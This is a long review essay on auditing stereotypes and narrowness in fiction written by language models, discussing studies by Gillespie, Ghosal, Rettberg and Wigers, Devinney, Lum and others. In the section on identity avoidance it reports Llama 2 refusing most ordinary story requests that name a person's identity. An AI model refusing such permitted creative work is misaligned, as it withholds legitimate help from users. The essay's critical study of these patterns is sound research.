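If a group's portrayal is narrow, texts about its members should resemble one another. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations*, tested this with 52,000 texts of about 30 words each from GPT-3.5. The prompts asked for 13 kinds of text, including stories, biographies and social media profiles, about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. A second program turned each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of texts about the same group in the same format:

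cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Texts with similar embeddings score close to 1. Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations, those about Asian Americans by 0.31, and those about Hispanic Americans by 0.18. The gap between women and men was only 0.037. Six other ways of computing similarity gave the same overall results for race and gender. The prompts named white people too, so naming a race can't explain why texts about the other groups were more alike.

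The reported certainty is exaggerated because the 13 million pairs come from only 52,000 texts, each of which appears in 499 pairs. The effect size is more informative, and it is modest. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random pair of texts about African Americans is more similar than a random pair about White Americans in roughly 59 of 100 comparisons, where 50 would mean no difference.

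Stories written by language models generally resemble one another. For *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, along with stories that people had posted in reply, and gave the same prompts to ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Human judges then chose which of two stories was closer in narrative to a third. When a model had written the third story, they chose a story by a different model over one by a person 91 percent of the time. In a larger automated comparison, most models' stories were matched with another story by the same model in 80 to 90 percent of cases, while the equivalent figure for stories by people was 31 percent. Raising the temperature did little to reduce the similarity. An auditor who finds that a thousand stories about gay employees are much alike therefore can't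 attribute this to how the model portrays gay employees unless stories that don't specify the employee's sexuality are less alike.

### Queer and non-queer personas in five settings

Ghosal and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of this kind. They looked for narrow portrayals and for what they call discursive othering, which means bringing up diversity, inclusion or a person's identity when the situation does not call for it. They used five settings: a tenant and a landlord, a patient and a doctor, a chat between friends, a student's letter of recommendation, and an employee and a supervisor. The model played the person with the stated identity in half of the prompts, and someone speaking to or writing about that person in the other half.

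The prompts named about 20 queer identities, nine marked non-queer ones such as "cis man", and three unmarked ones such as "man". The four models were Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5 35B. Before comparing the texts, the researchers removed the identity terms so that a program could not tell them apart just by finding the word "gay".

These texts are letters or replies in role-played conversations, and most have a speaker but no plot. The results therefore show what the models associate with queer people in everyday situations, but an auditor of fiction would need to test whether the same associations shape plots.

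The first of the team's three methods was a naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that learns how often each word occurs in each class of text. Given a new text, it picks the class g with the highest score:

score(g) = log P(g) + Σ log P(w | g)

The sum runs over the words w in the text, and P(g) is the share of texts in the class. The researchers looked at recall, the proportion of a class's texts that the classifier identifies correctly. They reasoned that if texts about queer people repeatedly cover the same few subjects, the classifier should recognise them more easily than other texts. Each cell in the table gives recall for queer, marked non-queer and unmarked texts, in that order.

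| Setting | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.3 | gpt-oss | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.87 / 0.79 / 0.73 | 0.85 / 0.83 / 0.67 | 0.85 / 0.38 / 0.33 | 0.82 / 0.64 / 0.18 |
| Medical | 0.84 / 0.82 / 0.75 | 0.91 / 0.92 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.57 / 0.30 | 0.94 / 0.82 / 0.24 |
| Chat with a friend | 0.94 / 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.94 / 0.91 / 0.83 | 0.79 / 0.48 / 0.34 | 0.81 / 0.66 / 0.33 |
| Recommendation | 0.92 / 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.87 / 0.38 / 0.40 | 0.73 / 0.41 / 0.84 |
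| Work | 0.88 / 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.92 / 0.82 / 0.75 | 0.86 / 0.46 / 0.42 | 0.75 / 0.56 / 0.49 |

The classifier's recall was significantly higher for queer texts in 38 of the 40 comparisons. The exceptions were Llama's medical texts, where recall was about as high for marked non-queer patients as for queer ones, and Qwen's recommendation letters, where recall was highest for unmarked students.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the classes differ in size. With about 20 queer identities and three unmarked ones, there are roughly six times as many queer texts as unmarked texts. A classifier that learns P(g) from such data is biased towards the queer class, which raises recall for that class and lowers it for the others. Qwen's recall of 0.18 for unmarked housing texts is worse than random guessing among three classes, as one would expect from this bias. A comparison with equal numbers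 of texts would be more convincing. The removal of identity terms was also incomplete. "Binary", presumably left over from "non-binary", is among the words most strongly tied to queer texts in three of Gemma's settings, and "queer" itself appears in the equivalent list for gpt-oss.

The words the classifier relied on are more revealing than its scores. In Llama's workplace texts, "inclusive", "unique" and "diversity" predicted a queer employee, while "specifications", "deliverable" and "software" predicted a marked non-queer one. When Gemma played a friend, "misgendered", "journey" and "hormones" predicted a queer speaker. The words for unmarked speakers were miscellaneous, including "oven", "villain" and "taxidermist". Qwen also stereotyped marked non-queer speakers, with "electrician", "plumbing" and "sports" among the top words for that group.

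The recommendation letters produced the least expected result. "Resilience" was among the top words for queer students in both Gemma's and Llama's letters, while Gemma's words for unmarked students included "honors" and "impressively". One prompt has a professor explain to a student why he or she will not write a letter. In Llama's texts, the words for marked non-queer students included "dismissive", "hostile", "jokes" and "marginalized". This suggests that Llama often justified turning down a student described as straight or cis by inventing offensive remarks the student had made about minorities. A researcher writing a codebook about the portrayal of queer people would be unlikely to include a category for such remarks.

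### Topic divergence

The classifier treats a text as a bag of words. For their second method, Ghosal and colleagues grouped the texts into topics, each identified by a few typical words, such as "noise, complaints, night". They then measured topic divergence, which shows how far the topics of texts about one group differ from those about another. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' topic distributions P and Q:

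D(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(t) log₂[P(t)/M(t)] + ½ Σ Q(t) log₂[Q(t)/M(t)]

The sums run over all topics t, and M is the average of P and Q. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the two groups have the same topics in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no topics in common.

The illustrative audit can serve as an example, again with invented figures.

| Main topic | Stories about gay employees | Unmarked stories |
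|---|---|---|
| Work task | 20% | 45% |
| Career | 12% | 25% |
| Colleagues | 13% | 20% |
| Family | 10% | 9% |
| Identity conflict | 45% | 1% |

The topic divergence here is about 0.25, mostly from identity conflict. Swapping the columns would give the same number, so the measure shows that two groups differ but not which has the narrower range.

Two random samples from the same distribution will differ a little, so the researchers used a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the group labels among the texts and recalculates the divergence. If the shuffled labels almost never produce a value as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Queer texts diverged significantly from both unmarked texts and marked non-queer texts for every model and setting, with p below 0.0001. The researchers also randomly resampled the texts 10,000 times (bootstrapping) to put a confidence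 interval around each score. With thousands of texts, even a trivial difference would be significant, so the p-values are a poor guide to how much the portrayals differ.

The scores can't be used to rank the models either. The program derives topics from the texts separately for each model and setting, so each score is based on a different set of topics. In the medical setting, two of Gemma's topics are about hormone therapy, while some of gpt-oss's topics have nothing to do with medicine. One of these, "json, role, assistant, content", probably reflects formatting code in the output. A higher score for one model could mean that it treats queer people more differently, or only that the program divided its texts into finer topics.

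The list of overrepresented topics therefore matters more than the score. Compared with marked non-queer patients, Gemma's queer patients talked more about hormones and pronouns. Ghosal and colleagues liken this pattern to "trans broken arm syndrome", in which doctors ask transgender patients about their gender during visits for unrelated problems. For gpt-oss, the topics overrepresented among queer patients also included "content, disallowed, assistant, roleplay". The model may have discussed its own rules more often when the patient was queer, which would be a difference in refusals rather than in how it portrays patients.

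### Whether people notice

A program might detect differences that no reader would see. The researchers therefore recruited LGBTQ+ people through the survey platform Prolific and showed them 204 texts from Gemma and 204 from Llama, again without identity terms. Three raters judged each text on a scale from 1 (certainly not queer) to 5 (certainly queer). The instructions included four worked examples. In one, a barista mentions rainbow flags at her café and a nonbinary colleague, and the suggested answer is "likely queer".

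Simply averaging the ratings would mix texts that give the speaker away with texts on which raters can only guess. The team used a statistical model to separate them. It assumes that a share p of the texts is ambiguous, and that raters call these queer half the time. For the other texts, each rater answers "queer" with probability θ. The probability that k of the three raters call a text queer is then

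P(k) = (1 − p) C(3,k) θᵏ(1 − θ)³⁻ᵏ + p C(3,k) (½)³,

where C(3,k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of three. The researchers fitted p and θ separately for queer and non-queer texts.

To do this, they had to turn the five-point scale into a yes or no and decide how to count a rating of 3, "undecided". They counted it as queer because this gave more stable estimates, but also reported the alternative.

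| Texts | Measure | "Undecided" counted as queer | "Undecided" counted as non-queer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, queer | Ambiguous (p) | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| | Called queer if unambiguous (θ) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, non-queer | Ambiguous (p) | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| | Called queer if unambiguous (θ) | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Llama, queer | Ambiguous (p) | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| | Called queer if unambiguous (θ) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
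| Llama, non-queer | Ambiguous (p) | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| | Called queer if unambiguous (θ) | 0.29 | 0.01 |

The results for queer texts hardly depend on the threshold. About 38 percent of Gemma's and at least 70 percent of Llama's made it clear that the speaker was queer, and raters almost never missed those. The results for non-queer texts are much less secure. For Llama, the probability that a rater calls an unambiguous non-queer text queer falls from 29 percent to about half a percent when "undecided" counts as non-queer instead of queer, which implies that raters were undecided in roughly a quarter of their judgements of these texts. For Gemma's non-queer texts, the threshold determines whether the data support a division into ambiguous and unambiguous texts at all.

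The human study therefore confirms that readers can often recognise a queer persona without being told. It does not establish that the portrayals are stereotyped, because a man who mentions his boyfriend in passing is also easy to recognise. Sojib and colleagues met a similar limit when they studied ageing. They used embeddings to test whether stories "for a person" were closer to those for younger or older adults, but had to add coding because similarity could not show who was capable and who depended on others. In Llama's housing texts, "partner" is one of the words most strongly tied to queer tenants, but counting the word does not distinguish a landlord who welcomes the partner from one who objects to him.

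## The case for reading repeated outputs closely

A reader can tell those two landlords apart immediately. Much of a portrayal lies in the plot, in how the narrator frames people, and in what the story leaves out, and counting can miss all of these. Researchers who read outputs closely still count, but mainly to decide what to read and to check whether an impression holds across many stories.

In 1952, the sociologist Siegfried Kracauer criticised American propaganda researchers for scoring texts on scales from "very favorable" to "very unfavorable". As Kuckartz explains in *Qualitative Content Analysis* (2019), Kracauer objected that texts could treat a subject very differently and still get the same score, so the statistics were more precise than the codes they were based on. Kuckartz suggests a table with a row for each case and a column for each theme, with coded passages in the cells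 instead of numbers. A researcher can read down a column to study a theme, or along a row to follow one case.

In the illustrative audit, a reader would use the count to choose the 450 marked stories about identity conflict. Suppose she reads 50 of them and finds that in 40, the gay employee waits quietly until a manager resolves the conflict (these figures are invented too). None of the five topics captures this pattern, but she can now write a code for it and apply it to the other 950 marked stories.

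### Five prompts, fifty times each

In *Generative AI and the politics of visibility* (2024), the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie combined reading and counting. Between 29 March and 14 April 2023, he sent five prompts 50 times each to ChatGPT, Google Bard and two modes of Microsoft's Bing AI. He could have automated the work and collected far more, but he wanted a set small enough to read. He started over for each request so that earlier answers would not influence later ones. These tools are long out of date, so the results are historical.

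The 1,000 requests produced 954 usable responses. Of the 46 that failed, 41 were for the news report about a white man and a black man, the only prompt that named anyone's race.

| Request | Usable responses | Common | Rare or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people meet, fall in love and live happily ever after | 198 | Straight couple (177) or presumably straight couple (20) | Queer couple (1) |
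| A couple wants to marry, and their parents object at a holiday gathering | 200 | Thanksgiving (139) | Queer couple (1); holiday that is neither Western nor Christian (0) |
| Someone faces discrimination at work, then cooks a favourite meal | 200 | Female protagonist (195) | Discrimination over disability, sexual orientation or pregnancy (0) |
| News report: a white man and a black man argue, and the police come | 159 | Police act reasonably (123) | Police act unreasonably (3) |
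| Riley, bullied in high school, finds someone who helps | 197 | "They" (90) or no pronoun (52) | Bullying over gender identity, race, class or disability (0) |

The result in the first row is close to symbolic annihilation. More of the love stories ended with a character's death (three) than featured a queer couple. The second prompt also produced one queer couple, and only in their story did the parents object to the couple's sexuality. A single case is weak evidence about rates, but a count of couples would have left this detail out.

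Counting the different occupations in the love stories would have suggested variety but missed the kinds of work that were absent. The stories were full of architects, bakers, librarians and detectives, but only seven of the 376 jobs fell outside white-collar work, among them one janitor and one carpenter. There were no factory workers, delivery drivers or farmhands. In the discrimination stories, everyone with a stated job worked in an office except five pilots and a chef, so the tools never portrayed the discrimination that people face on a building site or a farm.

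The tools' news reports usually described both men as equally to blame. When only one man started the argument, he was white in 52 reports and black in 12. An auditor looking only for racial stereotypes might have stopped there, but Gillespie also looked at how the reports framed the police. He found that they almost uniformly portrayed the police as sensible and effective, despite years of public argument about police violence.

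The Riley stories have a similar split. ChatGPT and Bing's balanced mode mostly called Riley "they", while Bing's creative mode avoided pronouns, even writing "Rileyself" twice. Nearly all the stories that used "he" or "she" came from Bard. But no story gave gender identity as the reason for the bullying. Riley was usually shy, or different in some unspecified way. Counting pronouns alone would miss this and make some of the tools seem very careful about gender identity.

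### What more repeats can and cannot fix

Gillespie and his assistants coded every response, but he declined to present the results as statistical measures because another 200 responses to the same prompt might have given different figures. This is a weak reason, since researchers can estimate how much a figure would vary between batches. If the tools had stayed the same, one queer love story in 198 would be compatible with a long-run share of up to about 3 percent, so queer couples would still be rare.

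The use of only five prompts is a better reason for caution. The prompt about discrimination, for example, also has the character go home and cook. Gillespie suggests that the tools may have associated women with facing discrimination or with cooking for comfort. Repeating that prompt ten thousand times would not show which association mattered, but a version without the cooking might.

A different prompt can also give a different impression of nearly the same models. On 17 March 2023, less than two weeks before Gillespie began, Nina Beguš collected 80 stories from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for *Experimental narratives* (2023). In her prompts, a human creates an artificial human, and then the creator or another person falls in love with it. She compared the stories with 250 that American crowdworkers had written from the same prompts in 2019, and found that the models' stories, especially GPT-4's,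 were more progressive about gender roles and sexuality. Gillespie did not compare the tools with human writers, so the two findings don't contradict each other. But someone who had read only the model stories Beguš collected would probably have worried less about the models' defaults.

The absence of queer couples did recur with another prompt and a later model. For *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a short, realistic love story about a nurse. Three other models judged 201 of these stories and found no same-sex couples. Rios-Sialer then supplied the opening words "At the altar, the nurse and his partner". The average score for a same-sex couple rose to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, but some stories did not keep to the opening. In one, the nurse is Sarah, and the man at the altar is her partner Marcus. A program that searched for "his partner"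 would have classified this as a story about a male nurse.

### One user, one story

Gillespie imagines 200 people who each ask for a love story and see only one result. The 199 who receive a story about a straight couple have little reason to wonder how often the tool writes anything else. The other person receives a story about two men and may take it for an error or a political statement by the company. None of them can learn the pattern from a single story, so they cannot object to it in public. Users would still be unable to see the pattern if the developers made queer couples more common.

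This is a strong argument for collecting many outputs, but not for reading them instead of counting words or topics, because researchers who do the counting also collect many outputs.

Gillespie argues that letting users ask for queer love stories solves only half the problem, even though the tools wrote about two men in love whenever he asked. Members of a group who want to see themselves in stories may well ask for them. But visibility also matters for everyone else, because seeing a group portrayed as part of ordinary life helps to establish that it belongs there, and people who are indifferent or hostile to the group will not ask for such stories. He compares relying on requests to arguing that one cable channel with black characters makes them unnecessary on all the others. If anything, this comparison understates the problem, because a television viewer may come across the other channel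 by accident, while a chatbot user never comes across a story that somebody else requested.

Users also tend to accept the default. Nearly every response satisfied Gillespie's prompts, so an ordinary user would have had no reason to try again and might not have noticed that the story could have been different. The differences that Ghosal and colleagues found suggest that even a user who asks for a different character may get a narrower story.

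It is harder to say how often a love story should feature a queer couple. Gillespie considers matching the LGBTQ share of the population, but points out that the American and global shares differ and that any target would be a political choice. In practice, a few design teams at a few companies would make that choice. A tool could instead ask users about their characters before writing, but most people would lose patience if the questions went on to race, age, disability and income. Gillespie therefore makes a stronger case against the present defaults than for any particular replacement.

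### One plot for 236 nationalities

Rettberg and Wigers describe how they found the small-town plot. They began by counting words, because their dataset contains almost 20 million of them. "Heart" was the most common word overall, and the Palestinian stories used "tree" and "stand" unusually often. Diagrams of the words that followed "stand" showed that Palestinian characters stand together or stand firm, while Norwegian characters mostly stand somewhere.

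Rettberg then read the Palestinian, Israeli, American and Norwegian stories closely and sampled many other countries. After about ten stories from a country, the same content kept recurring. Colleagues from various countries also read stories about places they knew. For the Norwegian set, the researchers marked the plot points by hand and drew the sequence most stories share. A young woman in a village, often just back from the city, walks into the forest and meets a guardian spirit, who warns her that people and nature are out of balance. She brings the community together or makes peace with herself, and the village becomes a model of unity or green living. In a story for Ghana, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones, so the protagonist organises a festival and teaches everyone the traditional dances.

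Close reading also revealed differences in framing. In one Palestinian story, Israeli soldiers attack a group of young men, and the villagers respond with marches, olive planting and a festival. In the Israeli stories, war is mostly in the background, and the opponents are masked vandals or developers who want to build hotels. Coders who recorded only whether a story contains conflict would mark yes for both the Palestinian story and the Israeli ones.

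The sameness of the plots is a form of narrowness, but comparing groups would miss it because every nationality gets roughly the same small range. If an auditor coded the plots and calculated the divergence between Norwegian and Ghanaian stories, it would be low, which would normally be a good sign. The auditor would see the narrowness only by comparing the plots with stories that people tell. In the best-known Norwegian folktales, for example, the hero Askeladden leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

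Plots also carry ideas about how people should behave. In *How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives*, an earlier essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Rettberg describes a Norwegian children's classic in which the police officer and the townspeople treat three food thieves kindly, and the thieves later save the town from a fire. She connects this story to Norway's preference for rehabilitation over punishment. A model could give every character a Norwegian name and still replace this plot with one in which the villains are punished.

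Rettberg and Wigers ask whether their prompt caused the similarity. They used one prompt and one model, and a request for "a potential Norwegian story" arguably invites heritage as a theme. In *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, Sedaghat Payam (2026) compared 51,240 stories by five models on 213 features of plot, character, perspective and so on. Stories that two models wrote from the same prompt were about 41 percent closer than stories from different prompts on similar subjects. The exact prompt therefore seems to shape the plot a good deal, though the figure doesn't separate the prompt's influence from habits that the models share.

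The prompt probably doesn't fully explain sameness in general, since people wrote far more varied stories than models did from the same prompts. Thennal D K and Hatzel also showed each model all the earlier stories and told it to write something as different as possible, but this barely increased the variety. The wording that Rettberg and Wigers chose may still have strongly influenced the particular plot about a village and a festival.

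### Identity as a subject to avoid

Some absences occur because the model refuses to write the story. In 2024, Devinney and colleagues generated stories with Llama 2 in English and GPT-SW3, a model for Nordic languages, in Swedish. They filled 51 prompt templates, such as one for a story about someone going shopping, with different terms for the person. While generating the texts, they noticed that Llama often refused, so they wrote a small program to find full and partial refusals. Llama refused 3.9 percent of the prompts about "someone" or "a person" and 55.4 percent of those that specified who the person was. The rate for specified prompts ranged from 9.8 percent for "a man" to 92.2 percent for "a white Christian".

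The last figure is surprising because one would expect a cautious model to avoid minorities most. Devinney and colleagues suggest that people so rarely specify majority groups that naming one draws attention to identity itself, a subject developers had trained the model to avoid. The refusals may have been meant to prevent offence, but a user who asks for a story about someone like themselves could reasonably be offended to receive a lecture on respect instead.

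GPT-SW3 had no comparable safeguards and wrote about race readily, but its results were worse in a different way. In 64 percent of its stories about violent crime with a white main character, the opponent was explicitly Black. One Swedish text claimed that it was impossible to write about nonbinary people because they are not real. An auditor who used a single method for both models would have missed either GPT-SW3's stereotypes or the other model's silence about race.

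For the close reading, a program selected the 25 texts most strongly associated with each of three gender categories. The researchers answered the same four questions about every text: which objects, settings and activities appear, how the text describes people and bodies, which narratives recur, and which stereotypes it uses. In the English texts, trans women worried about rejection or harassment, while other women worried about things like work presentations. Stories about trans people tended to have uplifting endings in which the character inspired others.

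The three researchers divided the English texts according to their own gender identities, reasoning that lived experience helps a reader notice patterns others overlook. As a result, differences between sets of texts could be partly due to who read them. The researchers met to compare their findings, but having each person read some of every set would have been a better check. They also warn that the program's selection was unstable in English, so some of the gender associations may be accidental.

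### Whether anyone can repeat a close reading

The evidence suggests that different readers can agree about plots if the question is simple enough. Without such agreement, it would be hard to repeat a study or compare models. In Thennal D K and Hatzel's study, two readers, one in India and the other in Nigeria, made the similarity judgements and agreed in 86 of 100 cases, where guessing would give about 50. The study then extended the comparison to all ten models using automated methods that agreed with the readers about four times in five. But these judgements show only that two stories are alike, and someone still has to read the stories to say what they have in common.

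A similarity score can also mislead if nobody reads the outputs. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known claim that language models all give much the same answers. They found that 20 to 32 percent of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the original study's threshold for sameness because both answers responded to the same prompt. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this.

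Researchers can also record plots in a standard notation. In the 1920s, the folklorist Vladimir Propp gave each recurring event in Russian folktales a symbol, so that a whole tale could be written as a formula. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) does something similar for Chinese fiction written by language models. Five continuations that DeepSeek wrote from one opening shared a sequence of amnesia, a discovery, a growing conflict, a new power and a decisive battle. Another team can check such a sequence event by event and compare it with those of other models.

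The objection applies more strongly to Gillespie's study and to Rettberg and Wigers's. Gillespie's team discussed difficult cases together but reports no measure of agreement, and Rettberg and Wigers say that most of the stories follow the plot but don't give a number. However, Rettberg and Wigers have published all their stories, so a second team could count how many of the 50 Norwegian ones fit the plot diagram. That team would need rules for what counts as a guardian spirit or a return from the city, and those rules would in effect be a codebook.

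## The case for auditing the requests people really make

An audit's result depends on its prompts, whether the auditor counts characters, compares topics or reads for plot. In most audits, the researchers made the prompts up. Auditors need real requests to find out what people receive, because invented prompts show only what a model can write. Even a strong bias in short stories about an unnamed employee reaches few people if hardly anyone asks a chatbot for them, while a milder bias in bedtime stories might reach many children every evening.

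Television researchers could use broadcast schedules and audience figures to find out what people watched. An auditor of a language model needs substitutes for both. Chat logs, the stored records of what users typed and what the model answered, can partly replace the schedules, but audience figures are much harder to replace.

### What real requests look like

WildChat is a public collection of more than a million conversations. The Allen Institute for AI gathered them by offering people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their chats published. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) searched the 573,453 English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 for requests for fiction. The median opening prompt was 103 words long, while the sample prompt in the illustrative audit, about a gay employee whose project is due on Friday, has 14 words.

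One user asked dozens of times for a time-travel story about a news editor called Meredith Lexington, often changing a detail between attempts. A 182-word version specified the names and jobs of the two main characters, the school Meredith attends in 1994, a scarf she buys at a market, and the murderer. It ended with an instruction to add some dialogue.

In this prompt, the user decided that Meredith and Andrew fall in love, so a coder who recorded a straight couple would be recording the user's choice. The model supplied the dialogue and most of the characters' feelings, and it could have introduced stereotypes there. An auditor of real requests therefore has to code the prompt as well as the story and separate what the model added from what the user asked for.

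### Whether one test predicts another

If bias were a stable property of a model, any reasonable prompt would reveal it, and the choice of prompt would matter little. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested this for gender and occupation. They began with a standard benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models. This one gives the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compares the probability that the next word is male, such as "he", with the probability that it is female. They used 40 occupations, half mostly female and half mostly male.

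The researchers then used the same occupations in three tasks closer to ordinary use. The models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job, short personas (the sketches of imagined users that product designers work with), and simple paragraphs for people learning English. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per occupation and task, and the researchers classified each text as male or female by its pronouns. They calculated three scores:

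neutrality = (1/O) Σ |p(m) − p(f)|

skew = (1/O) Σ [p(m) − p(f)]

stereotype = (1/O) Σ [p(s) − p(a)]

Here O is the number of occupations, and p(m) and p(f) are the shares of male and female texts for an occupation. p(s) and p(a) are the shares that match and contradict the occupation's real majority gender. Despite its name, the neutrality score is 0 for a perfectly balanced model. A model that always gave an occupation its majority gender would have a neutrality score of 1, a stereotype score of 1 and a skew of 0. A model that made everyone female would also have a neutrality score of 1, but its stereotype score would be 0 and its skew −1.

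The table shows how closely the benchmark's ranking of seven models matched their ranking on each task. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

| Task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average was 0.12. The tasks hardly predicted one another either, even with GPT-4 and Mixtral added to the comparison. The average correlation was 0.04 between bedtime stories and personas, 0.06 between bedtime stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between personas and language exercises.

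The study covered only seven models, all now old, which is too few to rule out a moderate relationship. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so even the 0.57 in the table could be due to chance. The study therefore supports only the limited conclusion that nobody has yet shown that these benchmarks predict bias in use.

The three tasks also only approximate real use. Lum and colleagues chose them from media coverage of how people use chatbots, say they have not validated them for realism, and recommend datasets such as WildChat for later work. The prompt for language exercises asks for "many third person singular pronouns", which makes gender easy to count, but a teacher may not write a request that way. Still, the weak correlations mean an auditor can't assume that results for workplace stories also apply to bedtime stories.

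### Real chats under different names

OpenAI has the logs that outside researchers lack. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) used 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers sent up to January 2024. First-person fairness means fairness towards the person using the chatbot, rather than towards people a system ranks, such as job applicants. ChatGPT can store a user's name, and at the time it had access to the name in about 15 percent of chats.

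The team kept each prompt and changed the stored name, so the model answered the same request once for a user called, for example, Mary and once for a user called John. They used only the first message of each chat because a different answer might have led the user to write a different second message.

GPT-4o then compared the two answers without the names attached. It judged whether it would be a harmful stereotype to give the first answer to a woman and the second to a man, to do the reverse, or neither. In an earlier version, the researchers told GPT-4o which answer belonged to whom, and it labelled nearly every difference harmful.

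Some apparent stereotypes arise by chance. Suppose that a request for project ideas produces teaching projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get teaching and the man engineering, and in another quarter it will be the other way round. The team therefore subtracted the second rate from the first:

net rate = P(stereotype) − P(reverse stereotype)

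In this example, the net rate is 0.

On random chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1 percent for all the newer models. Story writing had the highest rate of the 66 tasks the team examined, at above 2 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 1 percent for the other five models. An average over all chats would have hidden the higher rate in story writing. GPT-4o's ratings correlated strongly with people's for gender (0.86) but weakly for comparisons of Hispanic and white names (0.34), so the results on race are less reliable.

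The study varied the user's name and left the characters to the model, so these low rates don't show that ChatGPT's stories portray groups fairly. If the model gave every user a love story about a straight couple, the net rate would be zero. Eloundou and colleagues also acknowledge that changing names can't detect bias that arises from differences in how groups write or what they ask about.

### How much of chatbot use is fiction

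Estimates of how much people use chatbots for fiction differ by a factor of more than 20. The lowest comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues), a study by OpenAI's economists and a Harvard economist. In that study, 1.4 percent of conversations involved "writing fiction", according to the news report *What do people actually use ChatGPT for*. The study drew on 1.5 million conversations, and ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Even at that rate, if each user had just one conversation a week, about 10 million conversations a week would involve fiction.

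Gupta and colleagues found that 34 percent of WildChat conversations involved requests for fiction. However, 2 percent of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80 percent of those conversations. When they counted only one conversation per user, the share dropped to 7.1 percent.

Differing definitions probably explain some of the remaining gap. The WildChat figure includes role-play, erotica and "what if" questions about existing characters. OpenAI's study puts editing or critiquing text in a separate category, which accounts for 10.6 percent of conversations and may include help with people's novels.

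The users are different too. WildChat's chatbots needed no account and were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine learning models, so they probably attracted technically minded people and some who wanted to test the models' limits. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) compares the Australian conversations in WildChat with OpenAI's own usage data. Writing made up a similar share of work-related conversations in both (38 and 40 percent). Outside work, WildChat users turned to the chatbots more for self-expression and much less for practical guidance. WildChat therefore seems least representative of leisure use, which probably includes most of the fiction.

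ChatGPT's logs also don't cover services designed for fiction. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examines Reddit posts by users of Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters. Users describe using it to overcome writer's block, write fan fiction and play out alternative storylines.

### What the logs leave out

The most representative logs are private. OpenAI's team described its method in detail but could not release the prompts, so outsiders can't code the same material for something else. Nguyen's group was able to do this with stories that Shieh's team had published. Company reports can also leave out whole kinds of fiction. Gupta and colleagues note that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic content, although 27 percent of the fiction conversations in WildChat were sexually explicit.

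A few people can dominate a sample drawn from a public log. WildChat's most prolific fiction user thousands of times began nearly the same scene, in which a character from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* unexpectedly goes into labour. A random sample of conversations describes the stories that the model writes, so it would include this scene many times. A sample with one conversation per user would include it at most once and is closer to what a typical user requests.

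A random sample of requests can also include too few examples of rarely mentioned groups. Suppose one fiction request in 500 mentions a gay employee. A random sample of 5,000 requests would contain about ten such requests, fewer than the 20 Latino characters that proved too few in the 1996 television study.

A log also doesn't show who reads the story. WildChat's users may have read their stories alone, shared them with friends or posted them on fan fiction sites. Karl Berglund, whose work Gupta and colleagues use as a comparison, had better data for audiobooks. He obtained listening records through a deal with a leading audiobook company and found that one person played the same trilogy repeatedly for more than five hours a day. Similar records for chatbot stories would have to come from the companies that run the chatbots, and even those companies don't know whether a parent read a story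 aloud.

### Why researchers still write their own prompts

Researchers who design prompts can fairly reply that they need control to find out what caused a difference. Suppose an auditor collects real requests for stories about gay employees and finds that the stories contain more identity conflict than other workplace stories. The model may have added the conflict, or the users may have asked for it. Real requests about two groups differ in many ways, so the auditor can't attribute the difference to the group named.

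Designed prompts can vary the group and hold everything else constant. Le Jeune and colleagues combined 79 attributes with 36 scenarios, such as finding a job or attending a reunion, to make about 2,800 prompts before translation. Because the scenarios were the same for every group, differences between groups could not come from differences in what users wanted. Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues found in *Biased Tales* that children's stories contained 55 percent more appearance-related attributes when the prompt described the protagonist as a girl instead of a boy. Real requests could not show this as clearly, since parents may ask for different stories for daughters and sons.

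Someone who prefers real requests can accept all this and still ask how often anyone sends such prompts. Lum and colleagues provide some evidence that the two approaches can work together. They tested Llama 2 with ten wordings of each task and ten of the benchmark, and scores varied less across wordings of a task than across wordings of the benchmark. The kind of request may therefore matter more than its exact wording. Researchers can use logs to find which kinds of request are common, then write controlled variants of each.

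### Combining logs with controlled variants

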